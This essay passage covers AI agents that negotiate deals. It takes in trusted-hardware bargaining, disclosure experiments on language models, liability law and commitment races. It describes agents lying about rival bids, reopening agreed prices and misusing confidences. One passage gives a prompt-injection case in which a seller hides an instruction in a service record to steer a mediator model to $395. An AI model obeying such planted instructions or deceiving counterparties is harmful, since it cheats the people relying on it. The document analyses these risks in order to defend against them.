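An inventor cannot sell an idea without describing it, but an investor who has heard it no longer needs to pay for it, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow analysed in 1962. Stephenson and colleagues propose a solution called NDAI, a play on NDA (non-disclosure agreement), in which both parties' AI agents bargain inside a trusted execution environment. The inventor's agent discloses everything to the investor's agent. If the agents agree, the investor receives the invention and the inventor receives the payment. If they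 do not, the environment deletes the conversation and outputs only "no deal".

Their model is short. An invention is worth ω with the investor's help and α₀ω without it, where α₀ is below 1 if the help is worth anything. In ordinary talks, the investor can take whatever the inventor reveals, so she reveals nothing and keeps α₀ω. Inside the protected environment, the agents apply the same Nash bargaining solution that gave $350 for the bicycle, and the price is

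P = θω, with θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

If an idea is worth $1 million with help and $400,000 without, θ is 0.7 and the inventor receives $700,000. Each side ends up $300,000 better off than if the negotiation broke down. In their main theorem, Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with faithful agents and secure enough hardware, the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure followed by a sale at this price.

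They also ask how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. Suppose machines from different providers each hold a share of the secret, and stealing it takes *k* of them acting together. Each provider's breach comes to light with probability *p*, independently of the others, and if any does, each thief pays a penalty *C*. The thieves all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and then get ω/k each. Theft does not pay as long as

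(1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] × C,

which gives their upper bound on the value of a safe secret:

ω ≤ kC × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]/(1 − p)ᵏ.

(Their intermediate line uses different probabilities, which do not lead to this bound.) With a 20% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $250,000. If stealing it takes three providers, the limit rises to about $2.9 million.

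The agents do not have to be perfect. The investor's agent may misjudge what to pay, but a budget cap limits how much it can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one example, the inventor should receive 60% of the value, and the best possible invention is worth 1. Without a cap, the investor's expected gain disappears once payment errors reach 0.4, but with a cap it stays positive for errors up to 0.6.

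Stephenson and colleagues think zero-knowledge proofs about the inventor's idea would not adequately replace the special hardware, because the investor has to know which questions to ask. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift receives proof that an item can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the item is an elephant. A proven fact can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, proof that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had succeeded would have helped rival programmes even without any details.

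The bicycle's buyer and seller could use such a mediator too. Inside it, his agent could say that he is free to collect today, hers could offer $20 off for that, and neither side would fear what the other did with the information. But the mediator can't check the most that a buyer would pay the way an investor's agent can inspect an invention. If his limit is $400, he can tell the mediator $340, and the protected environment will keep the lie secret just as it would the truth. The theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite still applies there.

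### Whether agents would use the protection

A secure environment helps only if the agents share information freely in it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models act for an inventor answering an investor's questions. A judge model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The experiment had 2,000 trials across four conditions.

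| What the inventor's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a protected environment | 0.30 |
| It was in one, according to its instructions | 0.45 |
| The same, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| The same, and an attestation check failed | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed less after a failed check. A passed check had little effect on average because the models reacted in opposite ways. Disclosure by Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while disclosure by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by about 71%. To save time and money, Bottazzi and Park ran the trials without real protected hardware. A test inside a real protected environment would be hard to score, because nobody outside could read the replies. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate in such an environment formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that could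 not.

The second row is the most worrying because anyone can write that the environment is secure. A few lines of ordinary code, rather than the model, could check the attestation and hand over the confidential file only if the check passes. This would keep a model from acting on a false claim, but it would not make an overly cautious model share information.

### Steering which agents people choose

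Evidence of what ran would also let a marketplace influence which agents its users bring. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue for mediating this choice before bargaining starts. In an invented example, two firms each choose between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. Acting in their own interest, both firms choose the cheap model and the second adds the tool, which gives each a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, at 3.91 and 4.23. Banning the tool raises their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second firm's payoff falls slightly, to 3.85.

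They then used data from bargaining between 13 language models, most of them now old. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models would raise the combined gains by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, and giving vouchers to users who comply, would raise them by about 30%, with the vouchers costing about a tenth of the original gains. These estimates are fragile. The 11% depends on also banning one Gemini model, because leaving it available creates a second equilibrium that is worse than no restriction.

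A marketplace that runs the models itself can enforce such rules directly, but one that only passes messages would need attestation, because a user could otherwise collect the voucher and then run something else.

### Probing and manipulation

Even a "no deal" result reveals something about the other side's limit. If the buyer truthfully reports a limit of $400 to a mediator that finds every possible deal, "no deal" means that the seller wants more than $400. Refusing one possible deal in ten at random would hide very little. If half of all pairs can trade, the limits would still fail to overlap in 91% of "no deal" results. A mediator that sends users draft terms or questions before the final result reveals more with every message.

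Repeated attempts do more damage. Suppose the mediator splits the difference between the reported limits, and the buyer starts at $250 and adds $10 each time he gets "no deal". On the sixth attempt he reports $300, the seller's limit, and takes the entire $100 surplus. The mediator can prevent this by allowing each pair one attempt, but then it has to keep a record of the attempt, so it cannot delete everything. The buyer could still return under another name, or whoever runs the machine could restore an earlier copy without that record. A fee of more than $10 for each failure would make this search less profitable than reporting honestly, but honest pairs whose limits do not overlap would pay it too.

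A mediator that runs on a language model can also fall for its inputs. A seller could hide an instruction in the bicycle's service record telling the mediator to recommend $395. The attestation would be valid, because the approved program is running exactly as its reviewers saw it, and it is the approved program that obeys the instruction. Secrecy makes this harder to catch. The environment returns only the final terms, so the buyer never sees the instruction and an auditor has no log to read. (The same secrecy could shelter collusion, which ARIA lists among its programme's risks.)

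Ordinary code can limit the harm. The mediator's language model could be restricted to describing the options, while a small program sets the price and rejects anything outside the limits the users typed in. The buyer might still pay $395 for a bicycle he could have bought for $350, but he could not be charged $420. But if many marketplaces used the same model as mediator, any bias in it would tilt every deal in the same direction.

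### Depending on the chip maker

With attestation, the seller has to trust the company that made the processor instead of the buyer. Anyone who obtained that company's signing keys could produce a valid attestation for a program that never ran. The seller also relies on the company to find and fix flaws and to revoke the certificates of compromised devices. For a $350 bicycle this is a reasonable risk, since breaking into a protected processor would usually cost far more than the sale is worth.

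If a marketplace runs every negotiation on the same machines, a single attack could expose all of them. Across ten thousand sales with a $100 surplus each, that puts $1 million at risk. Spreading secrets across several providers, as Stephenson and colleagues suggest, helps only if their devices fail independently. Using three providers adds little protection if all their chips have the same flaw.

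Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trust in the chip maker, but so far they are practical only for keeping simple rules secret. The buyer could use cryptography for his price offers and a protected processor for the conversation about collection dates and child-seat mounts. A breach of the chip would then expose the conversation, but the seller could still verify every offer. For hardware that is not yet fully reliable, Stephenson and colleagues recommend clearer rules on who is liable when data leaks or an agent misbehaves.

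## The case for law and liability

A homeowner and a buyer can do business through the homeowner's estate agent without knowing what the agent is thinking, because the law determines what the agent may agree to, what duties the agent owes, and who pays if something goes wrong. On this view, AI agents need the same treatment. The bicycle's seller doesn't have to understand the buyer's software if the agreements it makes bind the buyer and a court would make the buyer pay for breaking one.

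Damages for breach of contract aim to leave the victim as well off as if the other side had performed. Suppose the seller fits the $25 child-seat mount after agreeing on $350, and the buyer then backs out. She sells to the dealer for $300 and claims the $50 difference from the buyer. After paying for the mount, she has $325, the same as if the buyer had gone through with the sale. If she could count on collecting the $50 quickly and at no cost, she could fit the mount without any assurance about the agent's code.

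Law can also deal with misconduct that nobody listed in advance. Rules against fraud and misrepresentation cover both a buyer's agent that falsely claims an item is scratched to get a refund and a seller who mails a box of bricks instead of the item.

### An agent that agrees to $420

Under agency law, an agent has *actual authority* to do what its user has told it to do, or what it reasonably understands the user to want. It has *apparent authority* to do what the counterparty reasonably believes the user has allowed, as long as that belief comes from something the user said or did rather than just the agent's own claim to have authority.

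Suppose a buyer sends a friend to negotiate and tells her to pay no more than $400, but she agrees to $420. She had no actual authority to agree to that price. But if the buyer told the seller "she's handling the price for me" and didn't mention the cap, the friend had apparent authority, and the buyer owes $420. He can then claim the extra $20 from his friend for disobeying him. If he told the seller about the cap, the deal doesn't bind him unless he approves it afterwards. If he was never in touch with the seller, the seller might have a claim against the friend, because many legal systems hold people liable for claiming authority they lack. If the seller then has to sell to a dealer for $300, her loss is $120.

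The law can make the friend pay because she overstepped, but an AI system is not a legal person, owns nothing and cannot be a defendant. If the buyer's AI agent accepts $420, the loss has to fall on the buyer, the seller or the company that supplied the agent. Strictly speaking, the software may not count as an agent. Clubic points out that since 1804 the French Civil Code has defined a mandate as a power that one person gives to another.

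Courts can still ask what the buyer led the seller to believe. A buyer who connects an AI agent to a marketplace where agents can accept offers gives the seller good reason to treat the agent's acceptances as his own. If he shows her a signed mandate capped at $400, she can't claim she believed the agent could pay $420, but she also learns the most it can pay. A payment service could check the cap privately and block a $420 payment without revealing the cap to her, but blocking the payment would not by itself settle whether the buyer owes the money.

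### Statutes and model laws

American law has recognised contracts between programs for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or saw the terms. The Act also lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct them. That could help someone who types $4,000 instead of $400, but not a buyer whose own agent pays too much.

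The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the model law supplements electronic commerce laws based on earlier UNCITRAL texts, which over a hundred jurisdictions have enacted. In the official text and guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Article 7 attributes a system's actions to a party using any procedure the parties have agreed on, such as a marketplace's rules. Without an agreement, it attributes them to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if that person did not expect the result or never saw the offer.

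Assigning the action to the buyer doesn't settle whether he has to pay. That depends on the rest of contract law and, in countries that choose to include it, on Article 8. Under this optional article, the seller may not rely on an action of the buyer's agent if two conditions hold:

- the buyer could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the seller knew, or should have known, that he did not expect it.

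The buyer would probably have to pay $420, because that is only $20 above his limit and a seller who has never seen the limit has no reason to suspect a fault. If the price were $4,200, any sensible seller would realise that something had gone wrong, and she could not hold him to the deal. A court would have to decide where between these prices the deal stops being binding, and UNCITRAL deliberately leaves the burden of proof open.

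Article 8 also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders. A seller who hid an instruction in her messages to push up the price would find it very hard to argue that she thought the buyer expected the result, though the buyer would first have to find the instruction.

If the buyer does pay, he may want the $20 back from the agent's supplier. The Model Law leaves that claim to other laws. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* do cover the contract between a consumer and the supplier of an AI assistant, as well as the purchases the assistant makes from businesses and the supplier's liability to third parties. The institute's members adopted them in April 2025, but they too are proposals rather than law. They would apply if the bicycle's seller were a shop, but not to a sale between two private people.

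Under the European Law Institute's model rules, summarised in *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), suppliers must let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. Suppliers must also deal with conflicts of interest and warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this was fair to traders, who have no control over a customer's assistant. She also thought some of the liability rules could burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission had a similar worry.

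Protecting a consumer whose assistant misbehaves shifts the loss to the shop or the supplier. If the shop bears it, the shop can rely less on what the assistant agrees to, and may wait for the consumer's personal confirmation before it fits a mount or takes down a listing. Making the supplier pay avoids this, provided the shop can collect the money.

### Ten bitcoins for one ether

Most of these rules depend on what somebody knew, so they are hard to apply when no person was watching the trade. The leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through its own software. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange began to run short of orders. Quoine's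 software then wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and it bought ether for them at the best price available.

The only price left was a fallback of 10 bitcoins for one ether, which B2C2's programmer had set so that the software would always have a price to use. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

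Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it, or should have. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority of the judges looked at what the programmer knew between writing the code and when the contracts were formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept a price of 10 bitcoins, and whether he set that price to exploit such a person. The trial judge had found that he set it mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted this finding and held Quoine liable for breach of contract. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades.

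By this reasoning, a seller who programs her agent to ask $4,200 for every bicycle, hoping a buyer's faulty agent will accept, could lose the sale in court. A seller who chose a high fallback price for innocent reasons might keep it.

The Court of Appeal tied its approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A small bargaining program whose concessions follow a fixed formula fits this description, and whoever wrote its rules can explain in court why each one is there. A language model may answer the same message differently each time, and nobody decided that it should accept $420. The supplier trained it and the user gave it brief instructions, but neither had this sale in mind. It is still unsettled whose knowledge should count. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer the user's state of mind from how the system was designed and used, but left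 the matter to judges.

Lies raise the same difficulty. Suppose the seller's agent invents a rival bid of $340 without her knowledge. Article 7 attributes the statement to her, but that doesn't prove she meant to deceive anyone. Many legal systems give the buyer some remedy for an honest but false statement, so he may still be able to cancel the sale. A claim that requires proof of dishonesty would be much harder to win, even though the agent's lie cost him as much as if the seller had told it herself.

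### Terms that firms can agree on now

Firms that trade regularly can settle these questions without waiting for legislators, either in a framework agreement or by joining a marketplace whose rules settle them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses for this purpose, written with UNCITRAL. The draft of 28 May 2026 is a working document that the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

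It contains three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome", for which a user may not have to answer. The definitions lead to different results for the $420 bicycle. Suppose the seller listed it at $450 and the marketplace's rules allow agents to pay up to the listed price.

| An outcome is unexpected if it | Is $420 unexpected? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the limits in the parties' contract | No, because it is below $450 |
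| is not what the parties could reasonably expect | Probably not, for a bicycle that costs $400 elsewhere |
| departs from the settings the user chose | Yes, because the buyer set $400 |

The third definition is the worst for the seller, since it depends on a number she can't see. A buyer who regretted paying $390 could claim that his limit had been $380. He would need a record made before the talks, such as a sealed copy of the limit, to be believed. The first definition protects her best, and a firm that sells to hundreds of agents would presumably insist on it.

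The draft also lets the parties list which systems they may use. Under one option, a party that uses any other system bears the consequences of what it does and compensates the other side for its losses. A seller who relied on one version's test record would then have a claim if the buyer switched to another without saying so, and attestation could supply the evidence.

### Anthropic's reported talks with law firms

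The rules so far determine whether a deal is binding and who pays, but they barely cover how an agent should behave while it negotiates. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about this, to learn how lawyers fight for a client while respecting a fair outcome. According to The Insider, the company is studying how hard its agents should press, when they should ask the user to confirm, and how far they should trust other agents. It has also considered having users sign a statement of what their agent may do and which rules it must follow. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment, so these may be early ideas that never reach a product.

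Lawyers are only partly a good model for AI negotiators. They owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, duties that Liu found language models often breach. But their rules allow some bluffing. The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct forbid false statements of material fact, but under the official commentary, a claim about what a client would settle for ordinarily doesn't count as one. An agent trained to those standards could not invent a rival bid for the bicycle, but it could still write "$340 is the most I can do" for a buyer willing to pay $400.

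Licensing may be easier to borrow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic's researchers, writing about their book market, compared AI agents with human brokers and advisers, who have to pass exams before they can practise. They suggested that agents might need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. The second test could catch an agent that negotiates well but towards the wrong limit, which a bargaining exam would miss.

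The American statute has applied to contract formation for years, so Anthropic went too far when it said in April, as NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* recalls, that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people don't exist yet. The claim is closer to the truth for conduct during negotiations. A supplier can set its own rules for that conduct, but the counterparty can't rely on them much unless the supplier publicly promises to follow them or a law makes them binding. The supplier's customers also gain when its agents press harder, so it may have an incentive to let them.

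### Claims too small to bring

Suppose the buyer refuses to pay for the bicycle. The seller can claim $50, but taking him to court would cost her $80 in fees and lost time, so suing would leave her worse off even if she were certain to win. A buyer's agent that works this out can reopen the price at little risk. By contrast, a firm with a $40 million contract knows whom to sue, and a $1 million legal bill is only 2.5% of what it could recover.

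Small claims are even harder to pursue when the buyer lives abroad. The seller has to find out which country's law applies and which court has power over his money. The Model Law could make the rules more similar across countries, but it doesn't help her collect a judgment. She may not even know who the buyer is if she has dealt only with an account name.

Some breaches never reach a court because the victim doesn't know about them. Suppose a buyer mentions in confidence that he is free to collect today, and the seller's agent uses this to get another $40 out of him. He sees only a price that seems a little high. If only one victim in twenty found out, the award would have to exceed $800 to deter the seller, but ordinary damages cover only the $40 loss. The buyer may not even have a claim unless the seller had agreed to keep what he said confidential, since people who haggle are generally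 free to use what the other side tells them.

Small losses are easier to pursue when thousands of agents run on the same model, because the same fault then harms thousands of people. A loss of $40 in each of 10,000 sales adds up to $400,000, which is enough to interest a regulator or a lawyer who brings group claims. But this works only if somebody notices the pattern and the law makes the supplier liable to people who were never its customers.

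### Logs, registration and insurance

Defenders of the legal approach reply that AI agents can keep a complete record, whereas human negotiators often disagree about what they said on the telephone. UNCITRAL lists operation logs among the information that other laws might require people to disclose, although it accepts that a user may have no access to logs held by an outside supplier. A log held by one party is also easy to edit. If both agents sign each message as they send it, neither side can later alter the conversation unnoticed.

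Logs could even help show that a seller's agent misused a confidence. A court-appointed expert could run the agent again from the same point, first with the buyer's remark about collecting today and then without it. If the agent consistently asked for $40 more when it had seen the remark, the buyer would have better evidence than he could get about a human seller. The expert would need many runs because a language model's replies vary, and someone would need to have kept the exact version of the agent and its instructions. The buyer would also need some reason to suspect the seller before asking for any of this.

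Evidence helps a seller only if there is someone to sue. Hadfield and Koh propose systems to identify and register AI agents, so that others can trace an agent to someone who is answerable for it. A marketplace could then refuse unregistered agents. A seller would not need to know the buyer's identity before the deal, but could find out later whom to sue. But the registered owner might be a company with no money to pay damages. Many governments address the same problem with cars by requiring drivers to carry insurance that pays the people they injure.

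Insurance would suit small sales better than lawsuits. If 1% of buyers' agents reopen an agreed price and each time cost the seller $40, a marketplace could add 40 cents and a margin to its fee on each sale, pay victims within days, and then pursue whoever was responsible. Over 10,000 sales it would have about 100 claims worth $4,000 in total, often against the same few agent suppliers. The policy should cover the seller directly, because insurers commonly refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing by the insured, so a policy in the buyer's name might not pay out if he had told his agent to cheat.

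Claims would be much higher if the breaches all came at once. If a faulty update made every buyer's agent on one model reopen the price it had agreed, the same 10,000 sales would produce claims of $400,000, a hundred times what the insurer had planned for. The insurer would have to cap its exposure to any one model or buy cover from a larger insurer, and either would raise the premium.

A flat premium also does nothing to discourage cheating, since a buyer whose agent keeps its word pays as much as one whose agent does not. The insurer could charge more for agent versions with a poor record, or refuse to cover an agent that runs without a payment cap. To set those prices, it would need test results, audits and proof of which version was running, much the same evidence a cautious seller would want.

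## Whether verifiable commitments prevent breakdown or cause it

Escrow, attested code and readable programs can make a promise believable, such as the bicycle buyer's promise not to reopen the $350 price, but they can also make a threat believable. The seller had good reason to ignore the buyer's threat of a malicious complaint, because once the talks had failed, filing it would gain him nothing. But if his agent runs attested code that files the complaint automatically unless she accepts $330, she should believe the threat. Refusing would leave her with $260, so she is better off accepting. If she has meanwhile locked her own agent into refusing anything below $350, the sale fails, his agent files the complaint, and she loses $40 that nobody gains.

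### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a bargainer can gain by giving up options. He imagined a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than a certain price. The bicycle buyer could likewise bet a friend $100 that he will not pay more than $310. Paying $320 would then cost him $420, more than the bicycle is worth to him. A seller who has seen the bet knows that haggling is pointless and that taking $310 is better for her than going to the dealer.

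Schelling pointed out that a delegate can serve the same purpose if the other side can see that his instructions are hard to change. An AI agent could be an unusually good delegate because its user can go offline, leaving the other side with nobody to persuade.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone can see the delegates' contracts, suitable contracts can make any efficient outcome the only equilibrium. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. For the bicycle, suppose the buyer's contract pays his agent a bonus only if the price is $350 or less, and the seller's pays hers only if it is $350 or more. The agents have no reason to settle at any other price. But if the buyer's agent earns a bonus only at $310 or less, and the seller's only at $390 or more, no price earns both a bonus, and they have no reason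 to settle at all. The theorem does not show how two strangers would come to sign matching contracts.

Most, but not all, of this depends on what the other side can see. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that hiring a delegate can help even when the other side cannot observe it. Whether it helps depends on the type of delegation, whether the parties meet again, and how likely the other side is to find out.

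Research on war gives a reason to want more commitment. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states would ever fight, since a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, the most plausible of his explanations are that states have private information they may misrepresent, and that they cannot credibly commit to a settlement. For example, a state that expects to be stronger in ten years cannot easily convince its neighbour that it won't demand more then, so the neighbour may attack now. The seller who won't fit a child-seat mount for fear that the buyer will reopen the price faces the same problem on a small scale.

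Fearon's problem is how to ensure that an agreement is kept, while Schelling's bet is a way to influence its terms. An AI agent's promise to pay $350 takes effect after both sides have accepted that price, so it cannot conflict with the seller's promise to ship. If the agent instead locks in a demand before they agree, the other side may be locking in a conflicting one.

### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, gives a simple example of how commitments can collide in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something they both want. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands, which total 120%, before either learns of the other's.

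In the bicycle sale, the seller gets 60% of the $100 surplus at a price of $360, and the buyer gets 60% at $340. Suppose that if only one side locks in its demand, the other gives way, and that if neither side locks in, they split the surplus equally.

| | Buyer locks in $340 | Buyer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Seller locks in $360 | Both $0 | Seller $60, buyer $40 |
| Seller waits | Seller $40, buyer $60 | Both $50 |

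If the other side locks in with probability *q*, locking in gains 60(1 − q) on average and waiting gains 40q + 50(1 − q). Locking in is better only if *q* is below 20%. If both sides lock in exactly 20% of the time, neither can do better by changing, and 4% of sales fail. But if the parties can lock in bigger demands, for 90% of the surplus, the same calculation gives a *q* of 80%. Then 64% of sales fail and each side's average gain falls to $18, compared with $50 if neither could commit.

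This game is a form of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that each driver has reason to throw out the steering wheel first, as visibly as possible. AI agents or their owners could end up in a similar "commitment race". Transparency might slow the race, because a party that watches closely can notice the other preparing to commit. It could also speed the race up, because a commitment gives an advantage only if the other party can see it.

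Agents that can make conditional commitments could each demand 60% unless they verify that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough to prevent breakdown, because the other side can exploit such a fallback by demanding more. A buyer who foresees this may make his $340 demand unconditional.

### What agents can do before they know each other's programs

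Agents in a real negotiation would not choose their commitments just once and simultaneously. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) allows for this by dividing the interaction at a time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to.

After T, the agents credibly report their demands and what each will do if they fail to agree. They then either divide the resource or lock in incompatible demands and do what they said they would. Before T, each agent can take three kinds of action.

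- It can commit to a constraint on its program. The seller's agent might bind itself never to accept less than $330 and leave everything else open.
- It can open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other side's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking through more strategies or developing better ways to prove what it will do.

The buyer gains by locking in $340 early only if the seller's agent will react to it. If her agent can show that it won't look at any commitments until it has settled on its own program, the buyer has less reason to rush. But his agent may do the same, and then neither agent will learn about a clash in time to avoid it.

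In this model, a program's behavior can depend on the other side's program. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Two copies of this program would split the resource equally, because the program never accepts less than half and so neither copy could prove that the other would give in. The program would take everything from one that always yields.

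In DiGiovanni's model, two capable agents can still end up in conflict, because DiGiovanni does not assume that they predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that the agents have no private information, and that only two of them interact, which leaves out reputation. DiGiovanni doubts that private information would change which remedies look best, but leaving it out is a large simplification for everyday sales. A seller who hears "never more than $340" cannot tell whether that is a tactical demand or the buyer's real limit, and if it is his real limit, she loses the sale by locking in $360.

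### Making breakdown less costly

One remedy reduces the harm done when bargaining fails, without changing the bargaining itself. The Effective Altruism Foundation describes two countries that could each win a war over a territory. If both trust the same simulator, they can let a simulated war decide who gets the territory. Each has the same chance of winning as in a real war, and neither suffers the damage of fighting one.

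*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed a general theory of such changes. In its main example, two countries claim a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield. The commissions can back their decisions with an army or send only a political leader. The first number in each pair below is the first country's payoff.

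| | With armies | Without armies | What the new instructions tell the commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

An armed country facing an unarmed one gets 5 and leaves the other with −5, so both normally arm. The new instructions forbid armies and tell each commission to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones.

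The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should demand and yield as often as they did. But when both demand, each country now really gets 1 instead of −3. If the chance of war was *w*, each country gains 4*w* on average. In the equilibrium where both commissions behave alike, each demands a quarter of the time, so *w* is 1/16 and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the change a *safe* Pareto improvement because it cannot hurt either country whatever *w* is, so the countries don't have to know *w*. They assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

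The buyer and seller could likewise tell their agents to bargain as if failed talks would lead to the malicious complaint, but never to file it. This would spare the seller the $40 loss when talks fail. The price would still be $330, because her agent would concede to the threat as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts this as an advantage, since neither side gives up bargaining power by taking part. A seller who thinks the buyer should not be able to extort $20 from her needs a rule against threats instead.

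A *surrogate goal* achieves something similar by changing what one agent cares about. Suppose the seller gives her agent a digital badge that is worthless to her, and makes it treat losing the badge as slightly worse than the $40 complaint. If deleting the badge costs the buyer no more than filing the complaint, his agent does better to threaten to delete the badge. If talks then fail, his agent deletes the badge and the seller loses nothing she values.

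The buyer will threaten the badge only if he believes that the seller's agent will concede as readily for the badge as for her real interests. The order may also matter. If the seller adopts the surrogate goal first, an agent that treats the badge as valuable sets her demands. If she sets her demands first, knowing that the buyer will later threaten the badge, she can demand more because she has nothing real at stake, and the buyer may then prefer to threaten something she values. The Center is therefore considering whether surrogate goals work only when agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitment.

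### A floor under the worst outcomes

Even if a safe Pareto improvement helps everyone, a party might refuse it because it fears the other side will bargain harder once failure does less harm. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) looked for an improvement that each party would choose for itself.

In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting in one of three slots. Each user gains 3 from meeting in their own favourite slot and 1 from meeting in either of the others. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and neither user gains anything. Each user may think the other's program will probably give way to a firm demand, so both submit programs that always choose their own favourite slot. Each program can read the other's code, as in the research on program equilibrium, but the users still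 don't get a meeting.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step to whatever program a user would otherwise submit.

1. The program checks whether the other program also has this step. If not, it does what it would have done anyway.
2. It works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If they would clash, each program names a set of fallback outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other's rule for naming fallbacks.
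4. If the sets overlap, the programs carry out one of the shared outcomes. Otherwise, the clash goes ahead.

Naming sets of fallbacks avoids a second clash over which fallback to use. Each assistant's set includes fallbacks that give the other user exactly 1, which is what that user would get by giving in completely. Both sets then contain the third slot, and the users meet there.

In general, each party gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome it likes least. A party can offer these fallbacks without encouraging tougher demands, because they never give the other side more than it would get by surrendering (unless it was already going to get more). Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that if both sides in a nuclear standoff would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, this guarantee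 rules out annihilation. The theorem shows only that a party expects to do no worse by adding the fallbacks, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also have to assume that a party that expects no difference will add them.

For the bicycle, the floor is much lower. If the agents can only name prices from $300 to $400, the seller's least favourite efficient outcome is a sale at $300 and the buyer's is a sale at $400. Each leaves that party no better off than walking away. The guarantee would therefore stop the malicious complaint but would not protect the $100 surplus. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher floor is possible in general, because some beliefs would leave the parties unwilling to go further.

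### Doubts about the floor

Some of the most specific doubts come from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked when they wrote the paper. In its agenda, the center questions three assumptions behind the result.

The paper assumes that parties choose their programs independently, although a real party might announce its commitment early to influence the other. The Center says its unpublished work suggests that the core argument holds without this assumption, but it has not finished checking.

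The second assumption is that nobody will bargain harder against an agent because it offers fallbacks. A counterparty might check only whether an agent offers them, and demand more from those that do. The Center also found a flaw in the published algorithm, which offers the fallback to any program with the right kind of renegotiation step, even one that has become more aggressive, so a counterparty risks little by demanding more. Offering the fallback only to programs whose demands have not changed appears to fix this, but the Center has not yet confirmed it formally.

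The third assumption is that each agent can verify what the other *would have done* in different circumstances. If the buyer's program demands $340, the seller needs to know whether it would have demanded $350 had she not offered a fallback. She cannot learn this from the demand alone.

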